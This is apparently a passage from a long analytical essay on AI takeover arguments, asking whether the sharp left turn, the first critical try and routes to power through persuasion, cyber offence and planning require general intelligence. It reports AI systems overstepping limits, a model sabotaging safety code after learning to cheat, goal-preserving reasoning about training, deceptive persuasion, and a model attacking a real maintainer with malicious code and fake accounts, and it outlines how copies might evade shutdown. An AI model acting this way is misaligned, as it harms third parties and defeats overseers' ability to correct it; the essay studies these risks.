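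Using a link shortener takes very little foresight. Like disabling the switch that takes no time to disable, it gives a system a little extra access with almost no effort, so a system can have a motive to do it even for a task lasting a few minutes. In the earlier cybersecurity incidents, too, the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. These cases show models overriding limits to finish a task, but they are weak evidence that any model seeks power for use beyond its task.

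A model that considers its own future training comes closer to the extended dispatcher. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions might affect later versions of itself. It did this unprompted, in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models. Sometimes it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and considered this when deciding what to do.

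Protecting one's goals from change is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supports. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the model's habit of protecting its goals grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards during training. If so, a developer could produce this part of the motive to seek power by accident, without trying to build a system that plans over long periods.

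All these models are broad, so their behaviour can't show whether a narrow system would do the same. The important feature of the GLM-5.3 case is that the model represents its own training and uses that information to select actions. A narrow system could also do this if its model of the world included the training process.

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes rules for "long-term planning agents", a category defined by how an agent plans, whether or not it is AGI. The rules would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones, because such an agent might behave well in a safety test only to pass it. The planning horizon alone would be a poor threshold, since a program that schedules a reservoir's water releases decades ahead has no reason to deceive anyone. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what regulators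 count as "sufficiently capable". Limiting what a planner's model of the world contains would address the motive to seek power more directly, but this would be hard to do with language models because their training text already describes off switches.

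## Whether the sharp left turn and the first critical try need general intelligence

A system with its own aims and a reason to seek power may still do little lasting harm if its developers notice the problem and retrain it. Premise 3 is that they will not do this in time, and people usually defend it with one of two ideas. The sharp left turn, a hypothesis from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) does not. The first critical try is the first situation in which nobody could correct an AI afterwards if it misbehaved. Both ideas come from writers who had general intelligence in mind, but only the sharp left turn depends on it.

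### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects some team to eventually build an AI that can master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology far beyond anything in its training. The AI would not need to practice its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first evolving to build rockets. Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, whose systems follow plain English instructions in video games, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions well. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities generalize far beyond its training, and it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful.

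Soares expects this because accurate thinking has much the same structure everywhere, while aims can vary freely. Many kinds of training lead to the same ways of forming true beliefs and workable plans. A plan to protect a forest and a plan to clear it both need correct facts about the forest, so learning those facts doesn't determine which plan the system will prefer. Soares calls good thinking an "attractor well" that capable systems slide into, and sees no comparable well for the aims developers want. Instrumental reasons, such as the usefulness of surviving, then work against any obedience the system learned earlier.

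*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits the hypothesis into three main claims and two optional ones. The right-hand column gives the sense of generality each claim seems to require.

| Claim | Generality required |
|---|---|
| An AI performs well in many domains for which nobody optimised it | Learning ability, or a connected world model that carries knowledge into new domains |
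| Optional: its abilities in different domains extend at the same time | Something the domains share, such as a general way of learning or a connected world model |
| Optional: its abilities extend in a sudden jump | None, because a single ability can jump |
| Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the change | None, because one new ability may be enough to defeat a technique |
| People cannot prevent the change, or align the system while it happens | None |

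Krakovna and her colleagues include the claim about new domains because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so it would have to pick up that ability from other training. This reason is weaker once the argument names specific abilities. Developers already train models directly on hacking, AI research and long projects, and a system could become dangerously good at one of them without generalising to anything new. It would need to generalise only to combine these abilities into a plan that nobody had trained it to carry out.

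One of the post's authors later noted that a more ordinary account of AI risk needs neither optional claim. It assumes that AI has far-reaching abilities and that people fail to intervene, along with some weaker version of the claim that alignment techniques stop working.

Capabilities could jump suddenly if one missing skill were holding back many others. The post gives the example of a system that comes to understand its own situation, including how its training works, and can then make much better use of abilities it already had. That single piece of understanding has a broad effect only if the system already had abilities in many areas.

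Soares's own version of the sharp left turn requires generality. He says he is talking about "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", not about AI improving itself, and in a follow-up post he describes the turn as a slide into the "AGI" capabilities well. But the claims in the table that most support premise 3, about techniques failing and people being unable to intervene, don't require generality.

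### Evolution as evidence

Soares's main evidence is human history. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, but our ancestors could not yet reason about descendants, so they evolved hunger and sexual desire instead. Once humans could reason about descendants, they still ate and had sex for pleasure, and they invented condoms. Some people expect AI to progress too gradually for any one system to take control of the future. Soares answers that humans abruptly changed trends such as the speed and altitude that animals could reach.

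Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. AI developers have no similar untapped source of progress, because they already spend most of their computing power training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they throw away.

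Pope still thinks very fast progress is possible, through AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data, but developers can experiment with both in advance. Pope also expects these systems to broaden their abilities less suddenly, since humans broadened theirs over a very long time, as each generation added to what the next could learn from. As for aims, modern people formed their habits in the modern environment rather than the ancestral one. Pope therefore regards them as the product of a separate training run and thinks their behaviour reveals little about how a trained AI would act in a new setting.

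This is a strong objection to the analogy, but it leaves open whether alignment will carry over. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the techniques to conflict badly with any of the advances. Most of the advances make training cheaper or more stable, such as better scaling rules and lower-precision arithmetic. It isn't surprising that alignment techniques survive such changes, and the changes are poor stand-ins for a system that keeps learning by itself.

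*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) is mainly concerned with such systems. Byrnes agrees that evolution is a bad model of AI training but thinks Pope leaves out part of what made humans unusual. Open-ended progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them, but Pope mainly discusses how they generate ideas and pass them on. Mathematicians built nearly all of mathematics without software to check their proofs, because they could judge which ideas made sense. Byrnes thought that the public models of early 2025 could not select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree, and places the sharp left turn at the point where AI systems can. The turn might take a couple of years instead of happening overnight. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that models now have some of this ability, at least within a single session.

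Byrnes replaces evolution with Ev, an imagined designer who gave early humans drives that suited Africa 100,000 years ago, including a liking for sweet food and high viewpoints, and then left them alone. Humans went on to invent ice cream and video games with beautiful landscapes, which Ev never had a chance to test. In this version, greater ability leaves the original drives intact but creates choices they weren't designed for.

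Byrnes's argument requires a system with both learning ability and a fairly wide world model, because a system that could learn only about chess would have no reason to interfere with people. It doesn't require a system that is good at most human tasks.

Byrnes also sets out the opposite view, that alignment extends further than capability. People can object to a weapon that nobody knows how to build, so a system that has learned their preferences could apply them to abilities it acquires later. Byrnes finds this plausible as long as people stay closely involved and can react to each discovery. He is more pessimistic about AI that learns for long periods without supervision, because what it learns may change how it understands the preferences it is supposed to follow. The two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of supervision.

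### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get alignment right the first time an AI operates at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, because a misaligned AI at that level would kill everyone and nobody would be left to try again. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares restated this as a gap between before and after. Engineers can study, change and test an AI while it is too weak to overpower people, but their methods have to work once it is strong enough to do so. The book compares the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't repair once it is far away.

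Carlsmith analysed the idea in a 2024 essay, placing the critical moment at the point when AI systems could first take over if they chose to try. One system might reach that point alone, or several might reach it only by working together. Carlsmith treats the moment as avoidable, since people might never give AI systems such an opportunity. He also points out that people can learn a great deal from smaller failures even if they can't learn from this one.

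Yudkowsky refers to a level of intelligence and Carlsmith to a successful takeover, but a first critical try requires neither. It requires only:

- **Irreversibility**: there is a point after which people cannot undo a failure.
- **A relevant difference**: conditions after that point differ from those before it in a way that affects how the system behaves or what its behaviour causes.

People could repair the system and try again if a failure were reversible, and ordinary testing would be enough if conditions stayed the same. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so 300 passes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But this evidence applies only to the conditions of the tests, and running 3,000 more under those conditions would not show how the system behaves under different ones.

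### A narrow case and a broad case

Suppose a company releases a program that repairs a flaw in networked devices and copies itself from one device to the next. It has information only about devices. Let *r* be the average number of further devices each copy reaches before someone removes it. If *r* is below 1, a program released on one device reaches an average of 1/(1 − *r*) devices in total and then dies out.

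| *r* | Average number of devices reached |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1.05 | No limit except the number of devices |

Suppose an update makes the program slightly better at copying itself and moves *r* from 0.95 to 1.05. Every earlier release died out after a few dozen devices at most, so the engineers expect this one to do the same. If the repair also ruins a common type of hospital pump, they can no longer recall the update. A small improvement in one capability has made the failure irreversible and the earlier tests misleading, even though the program has no breadth, learning ability, connected world model or aims.

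The harm falls far short of takeover or prepotence, but the case shows that premise 3 can hold for a specialised system. It does not support premise 2 or premise 4.

For a broad case, suppose a developer lets a highly capable model run its computers, its security and most of its research, to the point where the model could seize power if it tried. If it succeeded, the failure would be irreversible because the model would control the means of correcting it. This situation differs from earlier ones because the model has a real chance of success. If the model has strategic awareness and aims that conflict with its developers', it has a reason to behave well until it has that chance, much as a model that reasons about its own training might behave well until training is over.

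A first critical try doesn't need general intelligence, but a connected world model makes the gap between testing and use much harder to close. In the narrow case, engineers can shrink the gap by testing the repair program on a larger and more realistic network, because the program will behave the same way whether or not the network is real. In the broad case, the model may look for signs that an opportunity is fake, so a test has to be realistic enough to fool it.

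### Gradual deployment

Developers release AI systems in stages, which seems to give them many small tries before any critical one. A reader of Byrnes's review argued that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, techniques that work on one should also work on the next.

The repair program shows when this is right. As *r* rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then to 0.95, the average outbreak doubles in size each time, so an engineer who tracks *r* will see the threshold coming, while one who records only that every outbreak died out will not. A capability can improve smoothly and still have abruptly different consequences, and small tries are useful only if someone measures the quantity that determines when the change happens, which here is *r*.

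A strategically aware system may never make the small tries. If it expects an attempt to fail, it has a reason to wait, and years of good behaviour could then reflect either good aims or patience. But the weaker systems that come first will probably be worse at judging their chances. Some of them are likely to try too early and get caught, which would give people the warning that gradual deployment is meant to provide.

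Byrnes replies to the reader that an AI that could keep learning as humans do might acquire new abilities between releases, after it had passed its tests and without any increase in computing power. Humans today have much the same brains as humans 100,000 years ago, but vastly greater abilities, because they kept learning. Developers could respond by repeating the tests while the system is in use. The objection from gradual deployment still holds if they keep doing so and can trust the results.

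### How alignment carries over in current models

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a model answered requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, including some answers that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the requests in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared, which suggests that it depended on the apparent intent behind the code.

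Later researchers found the effect fairly easy to produce. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers linked it to internal features that resemble a "toxic persona", and restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

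These results count against a simple reading of Soares's argument, in which ability spreads across domains while alignment stays in the domains where developers trained it. Something like a general character seems to spread too, and a little training can make it better or worse. This is encouraging if developers train the right character, but a small mistake in one domain could also spoil it in all the others. A narrow system, such as a program that only schedules deliveries, doesn't have this problem because it has no other domain for bad behavior to spread to.

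But good behaviour doesn't always carry over from one kind of task to another. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training and also sabotaged code meant for safety research. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of its misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a comparable split in Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had live internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code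 to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in simulation. Models that work on long tasks rely on written summaries of their progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed.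 When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

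Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Less capable Claude models gave fewer of these reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it a form of "motivated reasoning", probably caused by training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training.

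They also built 100 other simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
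| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back for practical reasons may attack once it is more capable. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of alignment, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real. Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its score is also hard to interpret.

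None of this amounts to a sharp left turn. Mythos 5's abilities did not jump between the question and the task, and *Sharp Left Turn*, a commentary on Soares's post, stresses that the hypothesis concerns a particular mechanism, not just the observation that abilities have spread further than alignment. The replays do support the weaker claim that alignment can fail to carry over, even when the relevant difference is ordinary. Here the difference was that Mythos 5 had a long, difficult task to finish. Anyone who had only questioned it would have found its judgement fairly sound.

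The incident was also the kind of small try that gradual deployment is supposed to provide. AISI noticed it, people investigated it, and nothing irreversible had happened. Later failures may not be as easy to catch, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

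## Takeover rebuilt from persuasion, cyber offence and strategic planning

Premise 4 says that an AI system that seeks power would succeed if nobody corrected it in time. People often support this by pointing out that more intelligent agents usually beat less intelligent ones, but this doesn't explain what the system would do better than its opponents. We can restate the premise without the word "intelligence" by listing what a takeover has to achieve and asking which abilities that would take.

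| Function | Abilities that could serve | Possible replacements | Generality required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Cyber offence, or skill at earning money | Persuading people to hand resources over | Little |
| Gaining human cooperation | Persuasion | Money, threats, or being so useful that people cooperate anyway | A model of how people behave |
| Avoiding shutdown | Cyber offence and concealment | Human protectors, or users who can't do without the system | Little against machines, more against people |
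| Outcompeting opponents | Strategic planning, with the means to carry plans out | Greater numbers, or opponents who can't agree on a response | A connected world model, and learning ability because opponents adapt |

Having several ways to perform each function greatly raises the odds of performing all four. Suppose each method has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. With one method per function, all four functions succeed about 6% of the time. With two methods per function, this rises to 32%, and with three, to 59%.

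These methods are not really independent, because they all depend on one plan. If the system has only a 20% chance of planning well enough, adding methods cannot raise its overall chance of success above 20%.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity because there would be so many of these systems. He assumes that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity and considers only whether they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

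Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so developers can run many copies on the hardware they used for training. Using figures based on Cotra's biological anchors report, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running each copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

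The result is very sensitive to both figures:

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run a copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3.2 million |

Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run a model is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and the training figure is about ten times the computing power that the report expected to be available in 2036. But Karnofsky notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give more copies, though at a later date. A model that takes more computing power to train leaves its developer with more hardware for running copies. However, Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly improve models by letting them use more computing power while they work, which reduces the number of copies that the same hardware can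 run.

The copies could increase their numbers by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run so that each copy needs less of it. They would also need somewhere safe from shutdown, which they might get by recruiting human allies or by hiding their activity on their developers' servers. Karnofsky thinks a relatively modest amount of secure property could house a huge population of AI systems.

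One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no system could dominate. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the systems coordinated with each other against humans, because the total number and resources of AIs would then matter more than who owned them. The argument therefore relies heavily on coordination, which copying a model does not guarantee. Two copies with identical training would have opposite aims if rival companies each gave one the job of winning the same contract.

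Karnofsky's argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require a broad range of abilities, since it assumes that each AI copy can do anything a human could do working remotely from a computer. Having many copies can make up for weaker abilities, but not for missing ones. For example, 300 million copies of a program that can only find software flaws would find more flaws than one copy would, but none of them could recruit an ally.

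Current models don't yet meet Karnofsky's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None performed as well as Epoch expects its employees to.

### Starting from one domain

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, begin with a single type of system, an AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state without human help. They argue that such agents could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds superintelligence, for three reasons:

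- **Feasibility.** Specialised AI tools could already carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack with little or no help. The weakest stage was deciding what to do with the access gained, and the remaining task was mostly to connect the tools.
- **Incentives.** States want to be able to threaten electricity, water and fuel supplies. A system that retaliates automatically would appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition would push them to deploy it before testing it fully.
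- **Persistence.** A rogue drone runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software can spread copies of itself across many networks, and defenders could never be sure that they had found them all.

In this argument a state gives the system the aim of doing damage, so the system does not need a motive to seek power. It also needs few abilities outside computing and military planning. But the argument's conclusion is much weaker than takeover. Dubber and Lazar use a definition of catastrophe that requires enormous losses but no transfer of power, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale.

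Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that network traffic follows clear rules, and that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms did over $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt. This shows that simple code can be very destructive, but the worms were only a few hundred kilobytes, whereas an agent that adapts needs a large model. Dubber and Lazar suggest that such an agent could put its full software only on machines with spare capacity and leave small programs elsewhere. That would make it harder to detect, but defenders would have fewer important sites to find. They acknowledge that splitting a model across distant machines also slows it down.

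The philosopher Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2025) reaches the stronger conclusion from four premises:

1. It is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible, people will build it.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned.
4. Misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity.

Dung mentions neither general intelligence nor any particular domain. The argument defines the system by its effects, and as with other such definitions, doubt about whether the system would succeed becomes doubt about the premise that people can build it. Dung supports that premise by citing the speed of AI progress and how capable systems already are. To assess it, we still need to know which abilities are improving and whether they are the ones a takeover requires.

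### Persuasion

The most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI models with human persuaders, many of them experts who could win large cash bonuses. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

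| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last comparison suggests that the models won mainly because they could supply more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits, and about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. This kind of persuasion requires broad factual knowledge and fast writing, but not necessarily a deep understanding of the listener.

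In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by 6.6 pence. The AI was over three times as effective, but the sums were very small. Most of the effects also faded. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

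People in these experiments had agreed to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone to have the open conversation.

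A takeover might depend less on average opinion than on a few people with access to important systems or weapons. Neither study tested whether a model could get such a person to break a rule and harm their own interests while colleagues warned them not to. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on what people did, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A model that is good at changing opinions might therefore be poor at recruiting accomplices.

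A system attempting a takeover might also be more persuasive than the experiments suggest, because experimenters usually limit deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. Such a system could use both. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a study in which researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum for debating opinions. Its accounts changed more minds than about 98% of users, partly by telling lies such as claiming to be a rape victim.

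Linch still places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, mainly because its visible influence on the world is small. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws a similar conclusion from the lack of evidence outside studies, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. The absence of visible effects is reasonable evidence against an overwhelming ability to sway large populations, but weaker evidence about private attempts to influence a few people, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice.

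In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that superhuman manipulation is reasonably likely soon and would be a key ability in many of the earliest routes to takeover. The experiments offer only limited support for this forecast, because much of the AI's advantage came from speed, and there is a limit to how many claims a reader can take in per minute.

### Cyber offence

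The evidence for cyber offence is stronger and goes beyond GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a common method for encrypting data and signing messages. The research took weeks. One weakness bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

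The RSA findings show that AI can help discover new kinds of weakness as well as search software for familiar ones. But human experts guided the work, and the keys belong to a legacy standard that well-run organisations have mostly replaced. The findings are therefore weak evidence that an unaided system could defeat modern encryption. Publishing a weakness also helps defenders, who can retire the keys still in use.

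There is also evidence from real attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in their cyber operations. Those cases involve human attackers, so they are better evidence of misuse than of what a system could do alone.

Cyber offence could help a system obtain resources and avoid shutdown, but breaking into a network is easier than keeping control of it after the owners notice. Dubber and Lazar recommend separating critical networks, keeping paper records and making sure people can run water and energy systems by hand. Each of these measures reduces what a system can achieve by hacking alone. If a society adopted them all, an attacker would need people or machines on the ground, and would have to use persuasion or money to get them.

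### Strategic planning

Nobody has a direct test of whether a model could plan a takeover, so evaluators usually measure the length of the tasks it can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead.

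In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, which warns against taking the exact figure literally. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 working weeks, so at that rate models would be able to finish year-long tasks in about 20 months' time.

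The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

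Results from real work are less impressive. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and it is often unclear what counts as success.

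The gap matters especially for strategy, which relies on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which official to trust, or whether a rival is bluffing, is closer to these tasks than to writing software. A long time horizon shows that a model can keep working towards a goal, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can choose a good strategy.

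### Plans that meet resistance

In most software tasks, nobody is trying to make the model fail, and a failed attempt costs only time. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which would take a person a week, and a model has an independent 50% chance of succeeding whenever it attempts one. Its chance of completing the plan depends heavily on how often it can try again:

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
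|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 73% |

A system that tries and fails to recruit someone may not get a second attempt, because that person can warn everyone else. Running many copies helps only while their failures stay hidden or look unrelated. A system would therefore need a much higher success rate to take power from alert opponents than to finish a software project of the same length. Alternatively, it could look for a plan with fewer risky steps, or wait until people had given it so much access that few such steps remained.

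Opponents can also adapt by changing passwords, disconnecting machines, offering an accomplice immunity or using AI systems of their own. But human opponents may respond slowly or refuse to share information with each other, which would help even a mediocre planner. None of the persuasion experiments or task-length measurements includes an opponent who learns what the system is doing and tries to stop it.

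Planning a takeover requires broader understanding than cyber offence or persuasion, because the system has to predict how a break-in will affect an election, how voters will react to a blackout, or whether an army will obey a disputed order. A system could excel at cyber offence with a world model that contains only computers, and the persuasion experiments required little beyond facts and fluent text. Unless the system can get the broader understanding from human allies, or its opponents barely resist, premise 4 still requires a connected world model, though not a system that matches people at nearly every cognitive task.

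## The sceptical argument that takeover fails without general intelligence

On the restated version of premise 4, a system needs a connected world model to take power, along with ways to get resources, help and protection. Sceptics reply that it would need far more, because opponents in a contest look for whatever ability is missing. At its strongest, their argument has five steps:

1. A takeover is a contest against people who notice what is happening and adapt, so much of it takes place in situations that nobody prepared for.
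2. To win, a system needs every ability the contest turns out to require, plus enough learning ability to handle surprises.
3. A system with all of that is AGI, whatever its makers call it.
4. AGI is an incoherent idea, or a very long way off.
5. Takeover is therefore impossible, or a very long way off.

Different people defend different steps. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts something close to the third. It argues that loss of control depends on AGI, while a model with narrow expertise is enough to help someone make a bioweapon or carry out cyberattacks. But it also says AGI would pose "unique and terrifying risks", so it doesn't dismiss takeover. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, supports the fourth step. The subtitle of Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

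In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive of it, but their main objection doesn't depend on that claim. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that people will lose control as a result. If they are right, a takeover would fail even if AGI arrived tomorrow.

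### Why one gap could be enough

Suppose a takeover requires four abilities, and a system has a 90% chance of performing well enough at each of the first three but only a 10% chance at the fourth. If the results are independent, its chance of succeeding at all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. Making the first three abilities perfect would raise this only to 10%. But if the system can buy the fourth ability or delegate the work that requires it, with a 60% chance of success, its overall chance rises to about 44%.

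These numbers are invented, and real results would not be independent, since one alert defender could spoil several parts of a plan at once. But however the results are related, the chance of success without help is at most 10%, the figure for the weakest ability. With help it is at least 30%, because the four chances of failure add up to only 70%. The chance of success therefore depends mostly on whether the system can make up for its weakest ability.

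Gaps in a system's abilities matter more when it has opponents, because they can shift the contest to areas where it is weak. If a system were superb with computers but poor at reading people, its opponents could make important decisions on paper and in closed rooms. An average score across many tasks would not show how badly this might hurt the system.

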